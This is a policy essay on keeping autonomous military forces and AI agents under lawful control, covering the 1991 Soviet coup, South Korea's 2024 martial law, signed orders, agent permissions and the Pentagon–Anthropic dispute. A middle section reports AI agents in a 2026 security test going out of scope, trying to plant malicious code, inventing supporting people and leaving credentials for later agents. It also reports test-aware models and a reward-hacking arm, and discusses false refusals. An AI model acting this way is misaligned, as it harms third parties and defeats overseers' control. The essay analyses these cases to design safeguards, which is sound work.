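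The plotters could now keep Gorbachev out of any nuclear decision, and The Moscow Times reports that nobody restored his link until the coup had failed. But his erased terminal couldn't send an order, and there is no evidence that Gennady Yanaev, the vice-president whom the plotters put in his place, ever received a working one. The other two terminals were assigned to the defence minister, who had joined the coup, and to the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev. Operators in Moscow deactivated both once Gorbachev's terminal had disappeared. The commanders of the rocket forces, navy and air force also reportedly agreed to stop the plotters from giving orders to the nuclear forces.

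In this report's terms, the plotters disrupted the command system but did not capture it. Tsypkin concludes that technical barriers made it practically impossible for one faction to seize the arsenal, and that the weakness was political. The KGB, whose chairman was among the plotters, ran the president's telephones and easily cut them off. The officers with the briefcase and their superiors accepted the cutoff out of long habit.

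It is less clear who could have launched the missiles during those days. Boldyrev testified that nobody could command the nuclear forces without the president's terminal, but the head of the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission said that the General Staff could have launched a retaliatory strike without the president. Both may be true if Boldyrev was describing the normal procedure. In that case, unelected generals had final authority over nuclear retaliation, a poor result for a system meant to keep a civilian in charge. The US senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev about this on 2 September and did not find the answer reassuring (National Security Archive, 2021).

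Accounts of the coup also differ on some details. Tsypkin counts Moiseyev among its supporters, but the Los Angeles Times (1991) had printed the same claim and a day later published a correction saying that nobody had established it. In September the newspaper cited Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev as saying that the KGB had taken the equipment to Moscow. According to the testimony, the nuclear officers carried it themselves on the General Staff's orders, though the KGB controlled the phone lines and the gate.

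Russia later took the president's bodyguards and telephones away from the main security service and gave them to an agency that answers only to the president. An army planning an autonomous force could learn from this to ask who runs the network that carries its cancellation messages. But the Russian remedy also protects a president from lawful restraint, as well as from plotters.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

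Nuclear orders are rare, and most are orders to carry out one of the plans that staff prepared in advance. An autonomous force would receive new and varied orders all day. If 1,000 vehicles each received 20 orders a day, and two people each spent a minute checking every order, the army would need more than 80 people working eight-hour shifts to check them. It would have to let software check routine movements and require human signatures only for a few kinds of order, such as opening fire or entering a city.

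Nuclear weapons also spend nearly all their time locked and under guard. The Pentagon requires at least two screened people to be present whenever anyone has access to one. Drones have to work every day, often close to the enemy, who will capture some and take them apart. Engineers must assume that an enemy can learn anything stored in any one drone, so they have good reason to store only public keys there. A lock like a permissive action link would still suit vehicles in storage or on training grounds at home, where soldiers seldom need live weapons at short notice.

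A general's signature on a broad order also doesn't show whether software divided it correctly into smaller ones. Each smaller order could carry the serial number and limits of the order above it, so that a vehicle could refuse one that exceeded those limits. This check could catch an order to fire outside the permitted area, but not a bad plan that stayed within the area.

The greatest difference is that in 1991 signals officers, operators and three commanders stood between the plotters and the weapons, and several of them used their own judgement. If software had been doing their jobs, and the plotters had obtained a properly signed authority record, nobody would have been there to deactivate the other two briefcases. Inaction was also the safe outcome for a nuclear arsenal, whereas Davidson's plotter, who controls 10 percent of an automated force, needs the rest of it to do nothing.

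### Agents that draft and relay orders

AI agents already do staff work, and an obvious next step is for them to draft orders or pass them on. These two tasks need different protection.

An AI agent that relays an order should carry the officer's signed text unchanged. If the agent alters a word, the signature check fails. It can still lose or delay the order, so the receiving unit should confirm receipt by another route. An agent that drafts orders should have no access to the officer's private key. The officer should read and sign the draft on a separate device that displays the exact text, because an agent that controls the screen could show one order and submit another for signing.

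Some orders will be too routine for this. A supply officer, for instance, may be entitled to order fuel for four battalions and may want an agent to handle two of them. She could sign a grant that lets the agent order up to 20,000 litres before 18:00. The cap has to cover the total, because an agent that could order 1,000 litres at a time without limit could empty the depot in reasonable-looking steps. If the agent uses a helper to plan routes, the helper gets a smaller share of the same permissions:

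*helper's permissions ⊆ agent's permissions ⊆ officer's permissions*

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. The depot should check the whole chain each time. Then, if the army dismisses the officer, her agent and its helper lose their authority as soon as the depot learns of it.

The agent needs its own identity so that someone can cancel its access without cancelling the officer's too. The agent may ask for more permissions, but a person has to grant them through a service that the agent can't change. It should also be unable to create accounts, extend its own deadline or edit the software that checks it. Eurasia Review sensibly adds that if an approval rests on old evidence, someone should renew it before the agent takes further consequential action.

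### Agents outside their scope

Several disclosures in 2026 suggest that telling an agent what not to do isn't enough, although it would be much easier. The best documented is the UK AI Security Institute's July test. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. The testers deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to support it. A human maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

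Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They occurred in nine of 43 runs for Mythos 5 and one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but these figures are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the task also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, though in others the agent had everything it needed and still went out of scope.

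The testers hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to stay off the open internet, so the agents broke no explicit rule. The incident shows that a task description and the model's training can't be relied on to prevent such behavior, but it doesn't show how well a clear prohibition would have worked.

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had, among other things, worked around restrictions to reach protected data, in some cases during ordinary use. Eurasia Review quotes the company as saying that its alignment training "is not yet sufficient or fully robust on its own", though the company also said the cases had minimal real-world impact. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), a second testing organisation also reported incidents in August, and some of the attempts to compromise outside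 systems that the two organisations disclosed were successful.

Separate identities and narrow permissions would have only partly helped in the institute's test. The accounts that agents passed to one another were on an outside website, where the institute couldn't cancel them. It could have blocked the agents from reaching the website, and it is now building such controls. The institute wrote in its report that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

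### Alignment in military AI

*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, examines why an agent might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its operators intended. The paper distinguishes misalignment from ordinary unreliability. If a targeting system has learned to look for the wrong things, making it more capable only makes it better at finding them.

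A misaligned model can pass tests. In one experiment, people watching through a camera rewarded a robotic arm for grasping an object. The arm learned to place itself between the object and the camera, which looked to them like grasping. Language models may also notice that they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated this in over 80 percent of some evaluations, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor, and it behaved worse when researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with that awareness. Sonnet 4.5 is a 2025 model, so these percentages are weak evidence about current models, but a model may still do well on a test because it knows it is being tested.

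The paper argues that misalignment may be more likely in military use. War produces situations that training didn't cover, and an enemy will try to create more of them. Developers also usually train models to be honest and harmless, whereas an armed force needs them to keep secrets, deceive an enemy and help use force, though only with authorisation. The argument is plausible but has little data behind it, and the paper acknowledges that researchers have done only limited work on whether military settings change how models behave.

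The paper's account of institutional pressure is more convincing. An agent that plans well is more useful if it can also send the orders, so each improvement gives commanders a reason to widen its permissions. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Expiring permissions help here because somebody has to decide to renew them, although people can renew them without thinking, as with any other approval. They also help if a model quietly stores credentials for later use, a danger the paper raises, because those credentials stop working when they expire.

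CNAS recommends exercises that assume the model is working against its operators. A human team gets the same access as the agent and looks for ways to do harm undetected. For an agent that drafts orders, the team might try to send one without an officer's signature, keep working past the agent's deadline or obtain a permission that nobody granted. Such an exercise can find gaps in the controls even if nobody knows the model's goals. It won't reveal a problem if the agent drafts an unlawful order at an officer's request, because the officer's signature will be valid.

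## Checking genuine orders from the top

An unlawful order with a valid signature would pass all four checks in the bridge example. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, gave orders of this kind on the night of 3 December 2024, when he declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. A week later, Kwak Jong-keun, the general in charge of the army's special forces, told the Assembly's defence committee that Yoon had called him on a secure phone and told him to break down the door and drag out the people inside, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Phone Call Revealed at National Defense Committee*. Better authentication would not have helped, because Kwak already knew that the caller was his commander-in-chief.

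Instant signature checks might have made things worse. An officer who receives an alarming message today can say he has to confirm it, and while he waits he can ask a lawyer or find out what other units are doing. He loses that excuse if his screen confirms the signature in a second. He also knows that other officers have the same confirmed order, which in Singh's account of coups is a reason to expect them to obey it. And a leader who controls the authority records can dismiss an officer who hesitates and give his vehicles to someone else within minutes.

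Torges's third safeguard, soundness of command, is meant to fill this gap by checking whether forces should obey a genuine order from the top. Soldiers currently do most of this checking, with limited help from the law.

### What the law asks of soldiers

US military law requires soldiers to obey only lawful orders, but a soldier who refuses an order takes most of the risk. The Manual for Courts-Martial allows a court to infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and states that subordinates disobey such an order at their peril. The inference doesn't cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. A soldier who obeys an illegal order can plead that he was following orders, unless he knew it was illegal or a person of ordinary sense would have known. Lieutenant William Calley offered this defence for killing villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, and a court-martial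 convicted him in 1971.

Section 11 of Germany's Soldiers Act also requires soldiers to carry out orders fully, conscientiously and at once. They may ignore an order that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose, and they must not follow one if doing so would be a crime. If they follow it anyway, they are guilty only if they recognise the crime or if it is obvious from the circumstances they know. A German air force school for non-commissioned officers teaches this with slides, the Bundeswehr's *Befehl und Gehorsam* ("Orders and Obedience"), that use everyday examples, such as an order to clean the boss's private car, which serves no official purpose. The school also tells soldiers of every rank to judge for themselves whether an order binds them.

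German law separates orders that a soldier may ignore from orders that he must refuse, whereas the main test in American law is whether the order was obviously illegal. Both excuse soldiers who could not have known that an order was illegal. This is fair to a 20-year-old private, but a plotter can exploit it by giving each unit a small, innocent-looking part of the plan, such as driving to the parliament and closing the east gate.

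Both laws also work by threatening people with punishment. A machine has no career or liberty to lose, so any legal limit on what it does has to be built into its design.

### Six hours of martial law

Korean law required Yoon to consult the State Council, his cabinet, before declaring martial law. He told six ministers of his plan, summoned six more to make up a quorum, and began the meeting once four of the second six had arrived. He never told the other seven ministers, according to The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*. The Constitutional Court later found that the meeting had hardly been a consultation. Yoon explained his purpose briefly, didn't say who would command the martial law forces, and gave the ministers no chance to express an opinion. He announced the declaration even though they hadn't signed it.

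The court's findings, in The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, describe what followed. Yoon told the defence minister to send troops to the Assembly. Soldiers landed by helicopter, and some broke windows to get into the main building. Yoon called the national police chief six times, and the chief ordered a complete blockade, so some members climbed over fences and others never got in. Troops also entered the election commission, where they took the duty officers' phones and photographed the computer system. Meanwhile, the defence minister told the head of military counterintelligence to locate the Assembly's speaker and party leaders for possible arrest.

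Yoon was in a hurry because the constitution requires the president to end martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members demand it. The Assembly had 300 members, so 151 votes would be enough. Yoon told Kwak that there did not yet seem to be enough members in the building, and he wanted those inside removed before there were.

Kwak passed the order on. Brigadier General Lee Sang-hyun, who led an airborne brigade, testified that Kwak told the troops what the president wanted and said they could cut off the electricity if necessary, as The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies* reports. Another order went through the Capital Defense Command. Its head, Lee Jin-woo, told Colonel Cho Seong-hyun to enter the main building and pull out the members, according to Cho's testimony in The Asia Business Daily's *'Martial Law Commander' Jo Seong-hyeon*.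 An officer named Oh, who said he had overheard Yoon's calls to Lee Jin-woo, testified that Yoon wanted the effort to continue even if the Assembly voted against him, because he could declare martial law two or three more times. One of Yoon's lawyers denied the allegations, according to Asia News Network's *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration*.

One important delay arose because the helicopters needed permission from Colonel Kim Moon-sang to fly over Seoul. According to I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, he refused at 22:46 and twice more because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. The helicopters reached the Assembly at 23:40, more than an hour after Yoon's declaration at 22:27.

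I-CONnect, a blog on constitutional law, also credits Colonel Cho, whom many Koreans admired for telling troops not to cross Seogang Bridge to the island where the Assembly stands. But in August 2026 special prosecutors charged him with an important role in the insurrection and said that what he did "cannot be seen as refusal of orders", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*. Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops* reports that the prosecutors have evidence he told the units at the bridge to leave their firearms in the vehicles and take batons. He may have been preparing to carry out the order with less bloodshed, or he may have been stalling and wanted to be sure that nobody got shot.

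Within three hours of the declaration, 190 members had gathered, and all of them voted to lift martial law, according to News Ghana's *South Korea Jails Former President for Life Over Martial Law*. Yoon gave way about six hours after declaring it. The Constitutional Court attributed the quick vote to "citizens' resistance and the passive performance of duties by military and police forces". The generals mostly passed the orders on, but people below them carried them out passively, moving slowly, asking questions or doing less than they could have.

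The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, by eight votes to none. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. According to The Dong-Ilbo's *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection* (2026), the judges held that declaring martial law can be insurrection "even if it appears to be an exercise of constitutional authority", if the purpose is to stop the legislature from working. In September, five commanders received sentences of nine to 18 years, with Kwak's at the lower end (The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026)). Yoon has appealed and maintains that declaring martial law was not in itself insurrection. Prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, and the appeal court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on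 ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

Two other cases bear on how a leader gets around a check. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld Yoon's seven-year sentence in the case that covered his exclusion of ministers from the cabinet meeting, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). In December an appeal court sentenced him to 23 years for ordering drones into Pyongyang in October 2024. He was accused of trying to provoke North Korea to create a pretext for martial law, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). A check that covers only whether there is an emergency would be weak against a leader who can start one.

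### If machines had carried out the orders

Nobody had a machine force that could have done this job in 2024, so everything in this comparison is inference.

The clearest difference would have been in airspace control, where software would have checked that the request came from an authorised command and approved it at once. Colonel Kim's refusals probably explain a good part of the 54 minutes between the first request and the landing, though the helicopters also needed time to fly there. Members were still arriving during those 54 minutes.

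Obedient vehicles would have held the gates at the Assembly no matter who was shouting at them, because a blockade mainly requires machines to stay in place. Pulling struggling politicians out of a chamber alive is far harder, and a drone that can only shoot would have been little use to a president who wanted to appear lawful. The generals' role might not have changed much, because they passed the orders on anyway.

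Some differences would have favoured the Assembly. A command system would have recorded the exact words of the order, and Yoon might have been more careful about giving it. Designers might have forbidden the machines to act against a legislature, in which case the machines would have refused immediately instead of hesitating at a bridge as soldiers did. Yoon's plan was poor, and a better-prepared president might have succeeded even with human troops.

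It seems safe to conclude only that obedient machines would have removed the delays in the lower ranks. It is uncertain whether this would have kept the number of members below 151. But the case suggests that designers should think about more than refusal. Colonel Kim mainly asked what the flight was for and didn't get a good answer. An automated system could similarly require every order for armed movement in the capital to state its purpose in plain words, and send a copy to somebody outside the chain of command.

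### Approval by several officials

One way to check a leader is to require other officials to agree. Nuclear forces require agreement through the two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with a weapon and two officers must act together to launch a missile. The rule stops a single rogue officer but doesn't restrain the president, because the two officers check whether the order is genuine, not whether it is wise. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him.

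The usual argument for leaving the decision to one person is that consulting others may take too long. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* explains that a president may have only minutes to decide if the country wants to launch before incoming missiles land. This argument is much weaker for sending armed vehicles into one's own capital, which can nearly always wait an hour. An army could therefore let a commander act alone against a foreign attack but require several signatures, such as those of the head of government, the defence minister and a senior judge, before any autonomous unit moves against people at home. In an emergency, named deputies could sign for anyone out of reach.

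Yoon bypassed his cabinet by inviting only the ministers he wanted and ignoring the missing signatures. The helicopters carrying the soldiers could fly without those signatures. If the vehicles had checked for them, he would have had to get the ministers' consent or replace the ministers.

The obvious way for a captor to defeat this check is to replace the people who refuse. Suppose three officials must agree, and each has a 20 percent chance of approving an unlawful order. If they decide independently, the chance that all three approve is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. Now suppose the leader can dismiss anyone who refuses and has five candidates for each post. The chance that at least one of five will approve is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent, and the chance of filling all three posts with people who will approve is about 30 percent. These inputs are invented, and a leader who knows the candidates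 would have better odds. It would help to have a waiting period, in which a new minister's key didn't work for the first month unless the legislature had confirmed the appointment, but this could leave a country short of keyholders after an attack that killed several ministers.

Officials may also approve orders without thinking. Military Times' *The military’s fabled ‘human in the loop’ for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article, describes the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine that halted so often, with such unhelpful messages, that operators got used to pressing a key to proceed. It gave six patients overdoses, and three died. Armies should therefore ask for high-level signatures rarely, because an official who signs 40 movement orders a day will probably sign the next one without checking it.

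### Approval by a second branch

A leader usually can't dismiss the legislature or the courts, so it is harder to get their approval by reshuffling the government. But getting their approval also takes longer, and a captor can try to stop them from meeting, as Yoon did when he ordered the gates blocked and the chamber emptied.

Part of the weakness is that martial law in South Korea continues until the Assembly votes against it, so a president gains by preventing a vote. In May 2026 six parties proposed a constitutional amendment under which a declaration would lapse if the Assembly rejected it or failed to approve it within 48 hours, according to The Standard's *South Korea parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law*. Locking members out would then have caused martial law to lapse. The amendment failed after the opposition boycotted one vote and filibustered to prevent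 another.

Even under that rule, a leader would have had two days to act, and Yoon's whole attempt lasted six hours. A shorter limit would suit orders to deploy forces at home. But after a real attack, the members might be scattered or dead, so the law would have to set the minimum number needed to extend the emergency and say whether they could vote remotely, which would bring a risk of forged votes.

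A leader can also ignore the legislature's vote. I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* notes that in 1952 a South Korean president disregarded the Assembly's resolution to lift martial law. Autonomous forces might be an improvement here. If their permission to operate in the capital expired after 12 hours unless the legislature signed a renewal, the vote would take effect even if the leader ignored it. Someone trying to capture the system would then target the person who holds the legislature's signing key and the engineers who maintain the rule.

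None of this restrains a leader whose party controls the legislature and will approve anything. Yoon faced an Assembly with an opposition majority, so South Korea's experience provides little evidence about that situation.

### Divided forces

Some rulers keep a presidential guard or a militarised police force alongside the regular army, so that no single commander can take the capital unopposed. Political scientists call this counterbalancing and class it as a method of coup-proofing. A plotter has to persuade the second force to join in or stay out. Counterbalancing does not delay orders in an emergency, because nobody has to approve them in advance, but forces that distrust each other may fight badly together.

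De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, tested this using data on security forces in many countries over time and 16 case studies. Coup attempts were less likely to succeed where rulers had rival forces, mainly because the rivalry gave some soldiers a reason to resist. The difficulty plotters had in coordinating the different forces mattered less.

The benefits of rival forces are limited. They cause resentment in the regular army, and De Bruin (2020), in *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, finds that this can provoke new coup attempts. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, a 2025 journal article, examines how dictators manage to divide their forces at all when the army might retaliate. A reviewer of De Bruin's book, writing on the website of PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, was "unimpressed with the ability of counterbalancing to prevent coups" and thought her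 findings consistent with that view, but also asked whether other ways of counting rival forces would change the results. In his doctoral dissertation, the political scientist Jonathan Powell found that coup-proofing prevents coups, but that authoritarian leaders who did a lot of it while at high risk of a coup were more likely to face an insurgency. Rulers who fear a coup are also the most likely to divide their forces, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

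This evidence mostly concerns coups against a ruler. It is less encouraging when the ruler is the one breaking the constitution, because a presidential guard usually answers to the president. In January 2025, Yoon used his security service to stop investigators with a valid warrant from arresting him. Against such a ruler, a second force is useful only if someone else commands it, such as a state governor or the legislature. Even that may fail, since the courts convicted the Assembly's own former security chief over the blockade of the Assembly.

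De Bruin's explanation also casts doubt on whether the method would work with machines. If rival forces defeat coups because some soldiers see a reason to resist, two fleets of obedient vehicles won't resist for that reason unless somebody designs them to. Otherwise, dividing them would only make a coup harder to coordinate, an effect De Bruin found less important. Forethought sensibly recommends that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup, but the history of counterbalancing doesn't show how well such a division would work without human soldiers.

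### AI that refuses

If soldiers' refusals matter and machines replace the soldiers, engineers could try to build the refusals into the machines. Forethought recommends rules requiring AI systems to follow the law. A vehicle designed to refuse illegal orders would have some advantages over a conscript. Threats of prison, offers of promotion and bribes wouldn't sway it, and it wouldn't start to obey because a coup seemed to be winning. The refusal would also work in an emergency without anybody's approval.

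People have to agree beforehand on which orders a military AI should refuse. Lawyers have argued for decades over when a president may use troops at home, and engineers can't settle that question by training a model. Whoever writes the rules also gains power over the force. A supplier could make an army's AI refuse a lawful government's orders, and a government could replace the rules in an update. Forethought describes a scenario in which a popular president demands AI that puts presidential directives first, with only minimal legal checks, and the courts allow it.

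Someone who captures the system might leave its rules alone and feed it false information. If a vehicle won't act against legislators but will act against armed terrorists, a false report that terrorists are inside the legislature may be enough to send it in. An enemy could also learn to make lawful targets look protected so that the vehicles won't fight. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, a Pentagon research centre, lists related open questions in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, including whether such systems could apply ethical principles consistently under stress or deliberate interference, and how anyone would verify this.

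False refusals are the strongest military objection to these checks. If 1,000 vehicles each receive 20 orders a day and wrongly refuse one lawful order in 1,000, there will be 20 false refusals a day. An order to help with a coup might come once in decades, so practically every refusal a commander saw would be a mistake, and some would get soldiers killed. Commanders would soon demand a way to override refusals, which a plotter could also use. If the check applied only to orders for armed action at home, and there were ten of those a year, even a 5 percent error rate would produce just one false refusal every two years on average. This seems a good reason to keep the list of orders that can be refused very short.

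A shared model also changes what a refusal rate means. If 1,000 soldiers each had a 10 percent chance of refusing an order, about 100 would probably refuse, though in reality they would influence one another. If 1,000 vehicles all ran the same model, with a 10 percent chance of refusing, there would be a 90 percent chance that every vehicle obeyed. Designers would therefore need much more confidence in that model than an army needs in any one soldier.

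South Korea's defence ministry has been considering a less drastic rule for humans. The Korea Herald's *Defense Ministry considers ways to enable troops to challenge unlawful orders* reports that service members would first object, so that someone could assess whether the order was legal. They could refuse only in certain cases. Machines could similarly refuse a few plainly unlawful orders and refer doubtful ones to a person outside the chain of command.

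### An order to guard a parliament

Suppose floods have cut off half of a capital city and looting has begun. The president lawfully declares an emergency. At 22:00 the president orders 50 autonomous vehicles to protect the parliament, where members will vote at 09:00 on whether to end the emergency. The police have warned of an armed group, but the opposition says the warning is made up. The law in this imaginary country lets the army protect public buildings in an emergency but forbids anyone from obstructing parliament.

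| What the vehicles receive | Legal position | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the building and let members and staff through | Lawful on its face | Obey |
| Search everyone who enters for weapons | Lawful if brief, unlawful if it keeps members from voting | Obey for a few hours, and notify the speaker |
| Keep everyone out because of a bomb | Depends on whether there is a bomb | Refer to a human outside the president's office |
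| Remove the members before they vote | Plainly unlawful | Refuse |

The bomb order is the hardest case. Approval by several ministers adds little if they have all read the same police report. An AI that can refuse orders still can't tell whether the bomb exists. People may die if it refuses and the bomb is real, but the president may steal the vote if it obeys and the bomb was invented. Stopping isn't neutral either, because a vehicle that stops in a gateway still blocks it.

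The speaker of the parliament is probably the best person to ask, because the speaker is in charge of the building and can't be dismissed by the president. The speaker could allow the vehicles to clear the building on condition that the order expires at 08:00 and the members can meet and vote elsewhere. An honest president who is worried about a bomb would lose almost nothing by accepting, but the conditions would defeat the purpose of an order meant to prevent the vote. Designers should look for conditions like these, which hinder a plotter much more than an honest commander, because then nobody has to work out at midnight which of the two is giving the order.

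The check could still go wrong. The speaker may be a partisan who would rather see the building burn than help the president, or may be unreachable in the floods. A deputy and a duty judge could stand in, but somebody would have to name them before the emergency.

### Why leaders resist these checks

Torges expects leaders to resist limits on their own orders, though they welcome protection against hackers. Even leaders who aren't planning a coup may object, because the checks take time and may fail in a crisis, and agreeing to them can sound like admitting that they need to be watched.

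South Korea has made only modest progress on such checks so far, though it ought to be one of the easiest places to introduce them, since soldiers had broken into its parliament on live television. Asia Today reported in May 2026 that the Assembly had made constitutional education compulsory for soldiers. The constitutional amendment failed. Opposition lawmakers raised a serious objection to a right of refusal, which was that people might abuse it and disrupt the chain of command. In December, according to a summary of a Korean newspaper report on the aggregator Head Topics, soldiers still had no procedure for objecting to an unconstitutional order or refusing it. The summary also says that the share of Koreans who call the martial law an insurrection has fallen from 71 to 57 percent in two years, so the pressure for reform may be weakening.

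South Korea also provides some evidence against Torges, since the governing party supported the amendment even though it would have bound its own president. Forethought argues that even powerful people have good reason to accept such limits if they don't know who will hold power next. This argument is most persuasive before an election or before the autonomous forces exist, when no sitting leader has to give up any control. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards while seizing power, but thinks that one person could not remove some of them, such as technically enforced terms of service and outside oversight.

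## Governing suppliers and giving outsiders the power to inspect

Technically enforced terms of service would let a private company decide what an army may do with its own command system. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court over a weaker form of this power, two limits set mainly by written terms rather than technical controls.

### What a supplier can do to a command system

A supplier can change the software, connect to it from outside, restrict how the customer uses it, employ the only people who know how to run it, and stop providing it. A contract can forbid or limit any of these actions, but the customer enforces it mainly by suing or withholding payment afterwards. An army that needs protection during a battle has to make the unwanted action impossible or be able to manage without the supplier.

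| Power | What a contract can do | What it can't do without technical or practical preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | Require notice and consent before each release | Stop a release that the supplier can install itself; the army's own staff must control installation |
| Remote access | Forbid it | Block it; the system must run on a network that the supplier can't reach |
| Usage limits | Remove them from the terms of use | Remove refusals that training has built into the model; the army must test for these or use another model |
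| Specialist staff | Require manuals, training and a notice period | Create military staff who have actually run the system alone |
| Withdrawal of service | Grant a right to keep using the software | Keep it running; the army needs its own copy and a replacement it has tried out |

The Marine Corps calls Maven government-owned and contractor-operated, an arrangement the United States has long used for ammunition plants. If the company running a plant leaves, the government still has the building and the machines. But software needs constant repair, so the Pentagon could own every line of Maven's code and still be unable to fix a broken data feed without Palantir's engineers. If Maven is closer to the software-as-a-service product that Stanley described, the Pentagon may not even own the code. An overseer could test how much the military depends on Palantir through an exercise in which the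 company's staff stood aside for two days while military personnel ran Maven, installed an update and restored a backup.

A supplier can be technically separated from the system it delivers, at least when that system is a language model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes such an arrangement for Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users. Once Anthropic has handed the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, the company can't alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it, according to evidence the government didn't rebut. The model doesn't change by itself. Updating it means training a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it. A monitor records risk scores, but Anthropic can't read them, and the monitor can't block anything.

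These arrangements removed Anthropic's remote access and let it update Claude only by offering a new model. Its remaining controls were whatever behavior it had trained into Claude and usage limits that it had no technical means to enforce.

### The dispute over Claude

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to replace all its usage restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services.

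At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard the case in California, noted that the second threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security.

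Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Both allowed up to six months for the change. The campaign against Iran began the next day, and the military used Claude to support it, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon was still using a supplier it had just called a security risk. This is an example of lock-in, in which a customer depends on a product too heavily to stop using it quickly.

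Hegseth made the formal designations on 3 March under two laws, based on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, who also led the contract talks. The next day Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. Less than a week later, Feinberg made Michael's office the authorising official for Maven. The same person had therefore negotiated with a supplier, written the case for excluding it, and taken charge of judging the security of a system that used its model.

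Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because one of the laws allows challenges only in the federal appeals court in Washington. The laws define the risk differently. Section 3252 of Title 10 concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) covers manipulation by "any person".

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic under Section 3252. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand, and had no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model. Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. The government later dropped this claim and argued that a future version might be poisoned. Lin permanently barred the government from enforcing the measures challenged in her court.

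Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude through training, so it could prevent the military from doing something without touching the model again. The two judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought FASCSA also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

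The courts also gave different accounts of the same events. The appeals court relied on occasions when Claude had refused government tasks. Lin found that in the refusal the government cited most, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had helped solve the problem. The appeals court also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. In Lin's account, an unnamed Anthropic executive had raised a question with a software vendor, and Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection.

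The appeals court was right that a model trained to refuse something keeps that tendency on any network. But every supplier trains its models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the technical argument is a weak reason to exclude Anthropic in particular. What set Anthropic apart was its stated limits, and the Pentagon could have avoided those by buying from another supplier, as Lin said it was free to do.

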